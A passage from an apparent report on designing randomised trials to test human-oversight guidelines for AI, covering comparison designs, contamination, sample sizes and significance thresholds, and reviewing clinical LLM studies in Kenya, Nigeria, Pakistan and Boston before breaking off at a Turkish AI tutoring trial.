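If the hospital had left out the middle arm, result A would show a fall of 0.5 percentage points, and the hospital might credit the rule, although the AI accounts for 0.4 of those points. Result B would show no difference, and the hospital might scrap a rule that prevents all the extra harm the AI would otherwise cause.

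The arm without AI is worth including only if the hospital is still deciding whether to use the AI. If staff already rely on it, the other two arms are enough.

The arms of the trial should be as alike as possible apart from the guideline. Kelly and colleagues warn against giving one group AI plus special training, because nobody can then tell which of them helped. This can easily happen with a guideline too. If the wards that must check every dose also get an extra pharmacist, the trial tests the rule and the pharmacist together. That's fine if the hospital would always introduce them together, but it provides little evidence about the rule alone.

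The hospital also needs to record what the comparison group does. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run or were running studies of how LLMs affect human performance. One of them pointed out that the comparison group always has some technology, so any effect is relative to that technology. Similarly, if pharmacists in the comparison group already check nine doses in ten, a rule requiring them to check every dose will probably have little effect.

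A hospital with several safeguards can test them together in a factorial design. Suppose it has a screen that shows each dose beside the patient's record, and a warning that highlights unusual doses. The hospital randomly assigns each pharmacist to use neither safeguard, only the screen, only the warning, or both. To judge the screen, it compares the two groups that have it with the two that don't. It does the same for the warning, so every patient counts towards both tests.

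This design relies on each safeguard working about as well with the other as without it. But the screen and the warning might catch the same errors. Suppose harm is 2.0% with neither safeguard and 1.5% in each of the other three groups. Average harm is then 1.5% with the screen and 1.75% without it, so the screen seems to prevent 0.25 percentage points of harm. Used alone, it would prevent 0.5 points. The hospital should therefore report all four groups separately. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a formal test of whether two safeguards interact needs about four times as many people as a test of either one.

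### Who gets the guideline, and when

The table lists five ways to create a comparison. Only the first three randomize who gets the guideline or when they get it.

| Method | How it works | Key assumption | A sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise individuals | Chance decides for each patient, student or customer | Treating one person doesn't affect another | Staff start following the guideline for the comparison group |
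| Randomise clusters | Chance decides for each clinician, class or branch | People enter the study in the same way in both arms | One arm recruits more people, or healthier ones |
| Randomise the date (stepped-wedge trial) | All sites start without the guideline and adopt it in random order | The analysis correctly allows for other changes over time | Sites adopt early, or the effect grows or fades and the analysis assumes it is constant |
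| Difference-in-differences | Researchers compare the change at sites that adopt the guideline with the change at sites that don't | Without the guideline, both sets of sites would have changed by the same amount | The two sets were already drifting apart |
| Interrupted time series | Researchers project the earlier trend forward and compare it with what happens | The earlier trend would have continued | An outcome that the guideline can't affect changes at the same time |

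Randomising individuals usually requires the fewest participants. It suits safeguards that software can switch on and off. For example, a bank's system can send a random half of AI-written replies to a human checker. It's less suitable for guidelines that change people's habits. A doctor who has learnt to compare every draft with the drug chart may well do the same for patients in the comparison group. This exposure of the comparison group to what is being tested is called contamination.

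Randomising clinicians or wards rather than individual patients reduces contamination, but it can bias recruitment. In *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, Hemming and Taljaard (2023) argue that researchers pay too little attention to this bias. Contamination predictably makes the treatment look weaker, whereas recruitment bias can go either way if staff know which arm they are in when they recruit patients.

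*Contamination in trials* (Torgerson, 2001) describes a trial of counselling to prevent heart disease in which nearly twice as many people joined the comparison arm as the counselling arm. Those in the counselling arm were less likely to smoke, so the modest benefit may have come from differences in who signed up rather than from the counselling. Hemming and Taljaard recommend recruiting people before randomising the clusters or, if that's impossible, using recruiters who don't know which arm each cluster is in. With an ethics committee's approval, a hospital can sometimes avoid recruitment by counting every eligible patient in its routine records.

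A trial can tolerate some contamination if it recruits more people. If 30% of the comparison group get the full benefit of a guideline, the difference between the arms shrinks to 70% of its true size, and the trial needs about twice as many people (1/0.7²). Torgerson calculates that randomising clusters instead of individuals reduces the number of people needed only when contamination exceeds about 30%. In mental health trials, *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* found that about one in eight people in the comparison group typically received the treatment, which would require about 31% more people.

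A larger sample makes it easier to detect the diluted effect, but *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* points out that the estimate will still be biased. Contamination could be much higher than one in eight for a reviewing habit, because the same doctor would treat patients in both arms. It makes more sense to randomise doctors, as Agweyu and colleagues did in Kenya.

### Introducing a guideline in stages

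A stepped-wedge trial is useful when a hospital group plans to introduce a guideline everywhere but can't train all its staff at once. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* describes the design as a valid option when a staged introduction is inevitable. But if nobody doubts that a guideline works, there is no ethical justification for making some sites wait just to measure its effect.

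The main weakness of the design is that most observations with the guideline come later than most observations without it. Suppose four groups of wards adopt a useless guideline in months two, three, four and five. Harm falls steadily in every ward, from 2.0% in month one to 1.6% in month five, because the AI is improving. Harm averages 1.9% across the months without the guideline and 1.7% across the months with it, so the guideline seems to work. Comparing wards within the same month shows no difference.

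Trials of AI are especially vulnerable to this, because models and their users' skills can both change within months. *Introducing the new CONSORT extension for stepped-wedge cluster randomised trials*, a reporting guide, requires researchers to say whether and how they adjusted for time. Researchers should also check how long the effect lasts. Doctors may review drafts carefully in the month after their training but skim them by the fourth month, and a single average would hide that change.

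The order in which wards start using the guideline should be random, because managers might put the keenest wards first. Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues (2015), in *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?*, discuss a planned trial in hospital wards whose investigators decided against randomising, partly for logistical reasons. They point out that randomising prevents systematic bias in allocation and makes the process more transparent.

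### When chance can't decide

When a regulator or chief executive has already decided who will adopt a guideline and when, Kelly and colleagues recommend the strongest design available without randomisation, with an explicit discussion of its assumptions. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees considered companies' phased product releases a missed opportunity, since academics could use them to measure effects at little extra cost. This works best when the release order depends on something like server capacity or geography rather than on users' enthusiasm or skill.

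Suppose a bank tells some of its branches to check every AI-written reply to a customer. Justified complaints at those branches fall from 30 to 20 per 1,000 customers, while at the other branches they fall from 28 to 24. Subtracting the fall of 4 from the fall of 10 gives a difference-in-differences estimate that the rule prevents 6 complaints per 1,000 customers. If the bank chose the first branches because they had just had an unusually bad year, the estimate is probably too high, since their complaints would likely have fallen anyway.

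If every branch adopts the rule on the same day, the bank can use an interrupted time series. Suppose complaints had been falling by 1 per 1,000 each month and stood at 30 per 1,000 when the rule began. Six months later they are at 20. The old trend would have taken them to 24, so the estimated effect is a reduction of 4 per 1,000. But if the supplier updated the model in the same week, the bank can't tell which change was responsible. The bank can also check complaints about letters that staff write without AI. If those drop suddenly too, something other than the rule is probably responsible.

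### Problems that AI adds

The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, and nearly all compared people with and without an LLM. The suggested remedies come from experience, and Paskov and colleagues didn't test them, but most are still useful for testing guidelines.

Of the nine problems in the interviews, Paskov and colleagues consider only model updates to have little or no precedent in earlier trials. A supplier may change a model, its safety filters or its hidden instructions without telling anyone. One interviewee's team found that the same model had begun refusing more requests, and they could no longer get the earlier version.

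Updating the AI model during the trial distorts the comparison most when the update reaches the two arms at different times. If both arms get it at once, the comparison is still fair, but the result combines the guideline's effects under different versions of the model. The best remedy is a contract that keeps the version fixed until the trial ends. Without one, the hospital should record which version produced each output, update both arms together, and report the results before and after the update. If an update halves the number of unsafe doses, pharmacists have fewer errors to catch, so a rule that was worthwhile before the update may not be afterwards.

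When both arms have the AI, contamination happens when the guideline spreads to the comparison arm. A pharmacist may mention the new checking routine over lunch, and a colleague in the comparison arm may copy it. The interviewees suggested separating the groups by place or schedule, using technical blocks, monitoring use, and offering an amnesty at the end so that people can admit to breaking the rules. The hospital could tie the new screen to individual logins and plant the same errors in both arms. If the comparison group catches more of these errors over time, the guideline may be spreading.

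Differences in AI skill can also distort the result. One interviewee thought that a novice might get little help from an LLM but do well with it after six months of learning. A guideline, by contrast, might help experienced users less, since they may already know which answers to distrust. The hospital should measure skill before the trial, then randomise skilled and less skilled staff separately so that each arm gets a similar mix. Both arms should receive any general training in using the AI.

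Some staff won't follow the guideline. Dropping them from the analysis could bias the results, because the people who comply may be more careful in general, and their patients might have done better anyway. Kelly and colleagues recommend starting with an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps everyone in the arm they were randomly assigned to. As a check, researchers can estimate the complier average causal effect, meaning the effect on patients whose clinicians follow the guideline because of the trial.

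Suppose 1.7% of patients are harmed in the guideline arm and 2.0% in the comparison arm. Clinicians follow the guideline for 70% of patients in the first arm and, by choice, for 10% in the second. The intention-to-treat effect is a reduction of 0.3 percentage points. Because the trial changed whether clinicians followed the guideline for only 60% of patients, the reduction among those patients is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 points. This assumes that being in the guideline arm has no effect on the other patients. The 0.3-point reduction is what the hospital gains by adopting the guideline, and the 0.5-point reduction shows what it might gain if more staff followed it.

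Staff will usually know which arm of the test they are in, and this can affect how hard they work. Researchers can at least have the outcomes judged by people who don't know which arm they came from.

### How many people the test needs

Suppose a group of clinics wants to find out whether a guideline reduces harm from 2.0%, roughly the rate of treatment failure in the Kenyan trial, to 1.5%. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for comparing two percentages:

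n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

- n is the number of people in each arm.
- z₁ and z₂ stand for the significance threshold and the power, as in the formula for the minimum detectable effect. They are again 1.96 and 0.84 for a 5% threshold and 80% power. For a 0.5% threshold, z₁ rises to 2.81.
- p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people harmed without and with the guideline, here 0.020 and 0.015.

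The part in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance, and comes to 0.0344. The denominator is 0.005², or 0.000025. At the 5% significance level, the clinics need about 10,800 people per arm. Halving the difference they want to detect would roughly quadruple that number, because the difference is squared.

That would be enough if chance assigned each patient separately. If the clinics randomise clinicians, they need more, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results and so each one adds less information. The intra-cluster correlation measures this similarity, from 0 for none to 1 when all of a clinician's patients have the same result. The design effect is the number by which the clinics must multiply their sample:

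design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intra-cluster correlation

Here m is the number of patients per clinician, which was about 94 in the Kenyan trial. With an assumed correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 93 × 0.01 = 1.93, so the clinics need about 20,800 patients per arm.

The correlation is the least certain number in the calculation. *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level* found a median of 0.01 in 17 primary care studies. It cites a larger analysis that also found 0.01, with the middle half of its values between 0 and 0.03, and another with a median of 0.045. These figures mostly describe patients of the same practice, and the correlation also depends on how common the outcome is, so the clinics should estimate it from their own records if they can. The choice makes a big difference:

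| Intra-cluster correlation | Design effect | People per arm at the 5% level | People per arm at the 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10,800 | 18,300 |
| 0.01 | 1.93 | 20,800 | 35,300 |
| 0.03 | 3.79 | 40,900 | 69,400 |
| 0.045 | 5.19 | 56,000 | 94,900 |

With a correlation of 0.01, the clinics need about 222 clinicians per arm, compared with 51 and 52 in Kenya. Hemming and Taljaard suggest adding a quarter more clusters if cluster sizes vary, which would mean about 278 clinicians per arm.

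Having each clinician see more patients has a limited effect on the number of clinicians needed. If each clinician saw 188 patients instead of 94, the trial would still need 165 clinicians per arm, and the number of patients would rise to about 31,000. However many patients each clinician sees, the trial needs at least about 108 clinicians per arm, which is the original 10,800 multiplied by the correlation.

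By the same calculation, the 20-ward test of the discharge-note rule is probably too small. Detecting a fall from 4 returns per 100 patients to 3 takes about 5,300 patients per arm before any allowance for clustering. If the correlation within wards is 0.01, the hospital would need at least 53 wards per arm, and it has ten. It could randomise doctors instead, if they don't share notes, or run the trial jointly with other hospitals. It could also test whether doctors correct more errors, which would need far fewer patients but wouldn't show whether fewer patients return.

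All these figures hold only if the guideline achieves the full reduction. If patchy compliance shrinks the reduction from 0.5 points to 0.3, as in the earlier example, the clinics would need about 61,100 patients per arm at the 5% level.

### How strict the threshold should be

Kelly and colleagues want new causal claims about AI to meet a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. They argue that early studies set precedents for a young field, and that researchers have many chances to pick an analysis that happens to give a positive result.

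The stricter threshold can greatly reduce the share of apparent successes that are false. Suppose researchers test 1,000 guidelines, of which only 100 work. With 80% power, they detect 80 of those. Of the 900 that do nothing, about 23 will seem beneficial by chance at the 5% level, so more than a fifth of the apparent successes are false. At the 0.5% level with the same power, only about 2 of the useless guidelines will seem beneficial, and about 3% of the apparent successes are false.

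The main argument against a 0.5% threshold is that the clinics would need 35,300 patients per arm instead of 20,800, or 70% more. If they kept to 20,800, their chance of detecting the benefit would drop from 80% to about 50%, and patients might go without a guideline that would have protected them. Naqvi and colleagues explain that the usual combination of a 5% threshold and 80% power treats a false positive as four times as serious as a missed effect. With a 0.5% threshold and the same power, the ratio becomes 40 to 1, which is hard to justify for a cheap safeguard that the clinics could easily withdraw.

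A stricter threshold also doesn't reduce bias. If one arm started with healthier patients, a larger trial would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects significance testing for studies of what AI enables people to do. It argues that these studies should instead describe in detail how AI changes people's behaviour, because regulators don't currently need a yes-or-no answer from them. Such descriptions would help the clinics understand why a guideline failed. But the clinics do have to decide whether to adopt the guideline, and without a reliable comparison they can't tell how much harm it prevents.

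Kelly and colleagues treat statistical significance as a matter of degree, and they allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. The clinics' trial could qualify for that exception. For an inexpensive guideline with one main outcome chosen in advance, the 5% level seems reasonable, provided the clinics also check the confidence interval against the smallest benefit they decided would be worthwhile.

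The case for 0.005 is stronger when a guideline takes up a lot of staff time or other organisations are likely to copy it. Another option is to run two separate trials at the 5% level. Together they would need 41,600 patients per arm, more than the single trial at 0.005, but the second could use different clinics and a newer model.

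## Testing guidelines in healthcare

Several research teams have tested LLMs in working clinics with real patients and have learned a good deal about how clinicians handle AI advice. Some compared care with and without the AI, and the others had no comparison group. None compared AI used under an oversight guideline with the same AI used without one, so their studies can suggest where a guideline is needed but can't show whether it works.

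### The Kenyan trial

Agweyu and colleagues ran their trial from April to July 2025 at 16 clinics belonging to Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the AI, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Both groups used the same electronic medical record. In the AI group, OpenAI's GPT-4o analyzed what the officer typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red meaning a critical concern. Officers could accept, change or ignore the advice.

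Treatment failure meant that within 14 days the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, and family doctors judged each reported problem. Neither group knew which officers had the AI.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the AI and 2.0% without it, but after adjustment the odds ratio was 0.77. That means about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the AI, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

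The officers' paperwork clearly improved. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they found the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the AI. The odds that they found the treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high. But the trial found no difference in several specific decisions, such as whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly for fever or started treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they are weak evidence that the AI had no effect.

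Reviewers attributed none of the trial's 27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths to the AI, but these numbers are too small to rule out a rare harm. According to University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, detecting modest effects on such outcomes could require more than 100,000 patients. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other. Those are small shares, but failures were rare too, so the missing patients could have shifted the result slightly.

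### How the raw and adjusted figures can disagree

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the AI, but the adjusted odds were lower. This can happen when the groups' patients are spread unevenly across clinics with different failure rates. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
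| Clinic with healthier patients | 1 of 100 (1.0%) | 9 of 600 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 31 of 1,100 (2.8%) | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) |

The AI group does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attend the clinic where failures are common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An adjusted analysis avoids the problem by comparing patients within the same clinic.

The split in Kenya was also uneven, though less so than in this example. The estimates favoured the AI in 14 of the 16 clinics. This fits the explanation, but the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, which makes the clinics look more consistent. Agweyu and colleagues don't give raw failure rates by clinic, so the explanation is likely but not certain. Randomising officers separately within each clinic would have prevented much of the imbalance.

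### Better notes without clear gains for patients

An earlier study of almost the same tool at Penda looks more positive. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. This meant one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits.

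Both studies found better notes with AI, and neither found a clear benefit to patients. In follow-up calls for the earlier study, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier study came from the clinic network that built the tool and the company that supplied the model, although independent doctors rated the errors. LLM ratings showed 22% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, a larger reduction than the doctors' ratings showed. A hospital that relied on LLM ratings might therefore overestimate how much its AI helps.

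Notes are a doubtful measure because an LLM can improve what a clinician writes without improving the decision. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers with a three-year diploma examined 660 patients and drafted a care plan for each, which they could revise after receiving feedback from an LLM. A physician examined each patient separately, provided the actual treatment, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

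The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said in 95% of cases that the LLM had helped them provide better care, but the physicians mostly disagreed. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the LLM reduced that share by only 0.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 2). The revised plans left out slightly fewer necessary medicines but included more tests of little use.

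Laboratory results didn't show much benefit either. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that turned out to be unnecessary, but more such tests for anaemia and urinary infections. They added 27 anaemia tests on the LLM's advice, and only one was positive. They missed about as many cases of all three conditions as before.

Academic doctors who saw only the records rated the LLM's effect more favorably than the physicians who had met the patients. The academics reviewed 59 cases, which Abaluck and colleagues had picked because the physicians' ratings showed serious harm or a large change. By the academics' ratings, the LLM cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points, compared with about 4 points by the physicians' ratings of the same cases. The 4-point fall could easily be chance.

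Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics may have better understood the long-term risks, or the physicians may have known that a patient was unlikely to keep up the treatment. The study can't show which group was right because the health workers' plans were never carried out. But it does show that whether an AI tool appears to work can depend on who the reviewers are, and the same could be true in a test of a guideline.

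### How well clinicians filter the advice

In all these studies a clinician made the final decision, as most human oversight guidelines require, so the results show how well this oversight worked in practice.

Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts in the Kenyan trial and judged that 71.6% of the officers' decisions to follow or ignore the advice were unjustified. They considered the advice sound in 918 cases, so at least 634 of the 716 unjustified decisions must have involved sound advice. The main problem was under-reliance on the advice, and a guideline that only told these officers to be more sceptical could make it worse.

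*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 records from the same clinics in 2024. The LLM gave actively harmful advice in 115 visits, and 67 of those recommendations (58%) appeared in the final notes. However, in 118 visits, a risk in the clinician's first notes was completely gone from the final version.

The records date from before Penda redesigned the tool in January 2025, so the rate of harmful advice may have changed since. Korom and colleagues describe an internal audit in which Penda's staff checked 100 outputs from the earlier version and found none unsafe. If the true rate had been 7.8%, as in the study of 1,469 records, a random sample of 100 would have had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing no harmful advice. The two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards for harm.

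In Nigeria, Abaluck and colleagues told health workers that the LLM could be wrong and that they should adopt only advice they agreed with. This amounted to an oversight guideline, but every health worker received it, so there was no group without it for comparison. To see how well the health workers filtered the advice, the researchers had another LLM, GPT-5, check whether each suggested change would bring the plan closer to the physician's. The table shows the share of suggestions that health workers followed, calculated from the published averages.

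| Type of suggestion | Would bring the plan closer | Would take it further away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All suggestions | 37% | 34% |

Overall, health workers were almost as likely to follow a bad suggestion as a good one. They were better at telling the two apart for prescriptions and advice to patients, but could barely do so for tests. The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, and GPT-5 may have misclassified some suggestions. Still, the pattern suggests that a guideline should concentrate on the decisions that staff find hardest to judge, rather than require the same level of care for every decision.

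These results undermine the assumption that clinicians will sort good advice from bad simply because they have the authority to do so. They don't show that human oversight is useless. None of the studies tested a clinic that applied every suggestion automatically, and such a clinic might have done much worse.

### Experiments with wrong advice, training and explanations

A few smaller experiments come closer to testing a safeguard, although they mostly use written cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received some that contained deliberate, serious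 errors.

KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the Saudi university's announcement of a talk about the research, reports that physicians given AI advice containing errors scored 14 percentage points lower than the comparison group. The announcement describes the comparison group as unassisted, but according to the trial's abstract, those physicians had error-free AI advice. That advice may have raised their scores, so part of the gap could be help that the other group missed out on rather than harm from the errors.

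The course didn't fully protect the physicians from bad advice, but since they all took the course, the trial can't show whether it helped. Another trial in Pakistan has the same limitation. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes 60 physicians who all had AI training, and the trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), shows that only their access to ChatGPT varied. In its announcement of what appears to be this trial, KAUST credits an "AI literacy intervention" with a gain of 27.5 points. If so, the gain came from having ChatGPT. To test the training, researchers would have to give everyone ChatGPT, train a random half, and include some wrong advice.

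Explanations of the AI's reasoning are another popular safeguard, meant to help clinicians spot its mistakes, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

Citations may make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin conditions, then saw an LLM's answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was right and the LLM was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where none of the sources seemed to support the LLM, but in only 8 of 23 cases where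 at least one did.

These numbers are small. Every answer came with citations, so the study doesn't compare advice with and without them. The errors that seemed well supported may also have been the most plausible. Even so, the gap is wide enough to justify a proper trial, and a hospital shouldn't assume that adding sources makes oversight safer.

A guideline could also require clinicians to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's, since the order might matter. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on a particular order.

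A registered trial at Lahore University of Management Sciences tests a safeguard more directly. DecenTrialz's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a plan to give physicians information about the LLM's general accuracy and colour-coded signals of confidence in each case. The trial, which was recruiting in March 2026, needs only 50 participants, so it may miss a modest effect. It also tests the two nudges together, so a good result wouldn't show which one helped.

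### Telling patients about the AI

Transparency principles often imply that patients should know when AI contributes to their care. In the Kenyan trial, researchers told patients during the consent process that clinicians would use a tool with AI, but patients never saw the tool and didn't know which group they were in. Satisfaction was the same in both groups, but that doesn't show how patients would react to being told that AI had influenced their own treatment.

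A hospital could test a guideline on disclosing AI use with AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Every reply would go through the same drafting and review, and a random half would carry a note saying that AI wrote the draft and a clinician checked it. The hospital would ask patients whether they knew AI was involved, and count how often they questioned a mistake. The note could make patients more alert to mistakes, but knowing that a clinician had checked the reply might make them less alert.

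A sensible failure threshold would be based on whether patients notice and understand the note, rather than on how satisfied they are. If patients have a right to know, the note serves its purpose even if it slightly lowers their satisfaction ratings.

### Evidence by patient group

An average can hide harm to one group of patients, so subgroups matter in any test of fairness. Agweyu and colleagues compared children with adults, day with night, weekdays with weekends, and patients with and without certain priority conditions. They found no sign that the AI's effect differed between these groups. However, the trial could have missed large differences, because it had only 196 treatment failures and only 356 patients came at night. The comparisons also didn't cover income, language or disability.

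Studies can leave out vulnerable patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE at a clinic in Boston. AMIE is a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms before an appointment. Patients had to have English as their primary language and use a device other than a phone, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. More than half of the clinic's urgent visits were by people over 60, but only 39% of the participants were known to be 50 or older.

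Some of these restrictions had reasons. For instance, nobody had validated AMIE for psychiatric problems. But a hospital that serves many older people or immigrants can't assume the results apply to those patients. A trial of an oversight guideline should recruit enough patients from such groups to estimate the effect on them separately, or at least report how many took part.

### What a study without a comparison group can establish

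The AMIE study was a small first test in which 100 patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and 98 of them attended the appointment. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it for any of four reasons, including a risk of clinical harm or a patient's distress. The patient's own clinician received the transcript before the visit. Google announced the study's publication in *The Lancet* in October 2026.

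None of the supervisors had to stop any of the 100 chats, though the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. Supervisors did sometimes step in with a comment. Brodeur and colleagues' preprint mentions three such cases, including a correction after AMIE described a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the published version, says supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

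This kind of study is useful for finding practical problems. Five patients couldn't finish because the system failed. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, clinicians said they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript or summary. A hospital that planned to rely on clinicians to check AMIE's work would need to fix that before starting a trial.

The study can't show whether AMIE improves care. Patients felt more positive about AI afterwards, but they were paid volunteers. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, but the clinicians who made those diagnoses could have read the list first. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis. The title of Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), raises a reasonable possibility, but testing it requires a comparison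 group.

The study also cannot show whether live supervision protects patients, because every patient had it. Testing this would require a trial that varied the supervision, for example by comparing live supervision with a review straight after the chat. Google's next step is a randomised study with the US healthcare provider Included Health, according to Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*.

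### Reporting standards

Three standards help readers judge studies like these. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol that researchers write before a trial, CONSORT-AI covers the report of the results, and DECIDE-AI covers small, early studies in live care. The first two add AI-specific items to general standards for trials.

SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI require researchers to state which version of the AI they use, what data goes into it, and how they deal with missing or poor-quality data. They must also describe the skills users need, how the output feeds into clinical decisions, and how they look for errors. DECIDE-AI focuses more on what happens when people first use a system. It covers how far users followed the system's recommendations, how their use changed with experience, what safety problems arose, and whether anyone modified the system during the study.

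Agweyu and colleagues followed CONSORT-AI. They named the release of GPT-4o they used and published its instructions, so other researchers can see exactly what they tested. Brodeur and colleagues used TRIPOD-LLM, a standard for research on LLMs. They disclosed that they switched AMIE to a faster model after 50 chats because it had become too slow, so the results combine two versions.

These standards govern what researchers report, and they don't require a comparison between AI with and without a guideline. A study can therefore meet them without showing a hospital whether the guideline works. An oversight rule fits naturally under the items on users' skills and on how AI output feeds into decisions, and researchers should give its exact wording there.

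### A trial of one oversight guideline

A clinic network like Penda could test this guideline: "Before moving past a red alert, the clinical officer must check it against the patient's history, examination and test results, decide whether to follow it fully, partly or not at all, and write a one-line reason." The safeguard would be a screen that shows the alert beside those parts of the record and stays open until the officer enters a decision and a reason.

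Officers in the comparison group would receive the same alerts from the same model, but could close them with one click. Both groups would get the same general training in using the AI. The network would keep the model version fixed and randomise 100 officers within each clinic, with 50 in each group. It would link the new screen to individual logins and check the logins regularly, because a software error in the Kenyan trial briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access to the AI.

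The main measure would be the share of decisions about red alerts that experts consider justified, which was 28% in Kenya. The experts would review 20 randomly chosen alerts per officer, or 1,000 in each group. They shouldn't see the one-line reasons, which would reveal the officer's group. This sample would give about 80% power to detect a rise from 28% to 38% if decisions by the same officer have an intra-cluster correlation of 0.1, which a pilot should check.

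Suppose the network decides that the extra work is worthwhile only if the share rises by at least 10 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval would extend about 7 points on either side of the estimate. If the measured gain was less than about 3 points, the whole interval would be below 10 and the guideline would fail.

The trial would need three further checks:

- Harmful advice is too rare in live alerts to measure over-reliance well. Each officer would also work through ten practice cases, half of them with wrong advice, to make sure the guideline doesn't lead officers to accept more errors.
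- Experts who see only the records may misjudge the decisions, as the Nigerian results suggest. A physician would examine a random 200 patients in each group on the same day and draw up a separate plan to compare with the officer's.
- The guideline might teach officers to avoid red alerts. In Korom and colleagues' study, the share of visits that initially triggered one fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group. If alerts become rarer in one group, the remaining ones may be harder, so the experts should also compare a random sample of all visits.

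The network would record treatment failures within 14 days for every patient, but 100 officers are too few to detect a modest change. If the guideline passed the first stage, several networks could join a second, in which both groups would again have the AI. To detect a fall in failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, each group would need about 222 officers and 20,800 patients, assuming about 94 patients per officer and an intra-cluster correlation of 0.01.

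## Testing guidelines in education

Education research, unlike the healthcare trials, includes a large experiment that gave people the same LLM with and without a safeguard. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two AI tutors on nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. Their paper, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, appeared in *PNAS* in 2025.

### The Turkish tutoring trial

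The trial took place in autumn 2023, in maths lessons for about fifty classes from grades 9 to 11 (roughly ages 14 to 17). The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three groups. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model and chat window but had hidden instructions to give hints and never the full solution.

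Each class had four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the semester's maths curriculum. The teacher reviewed a topic, students worked through practice problems with whatever help their group had, and then everyone took an exam on very similar problems without books or laptops. Independent graders marked the work. For each tutor, the table shows the average score without AI plus the tutor's estimated effect.

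| Average score out of 100 | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
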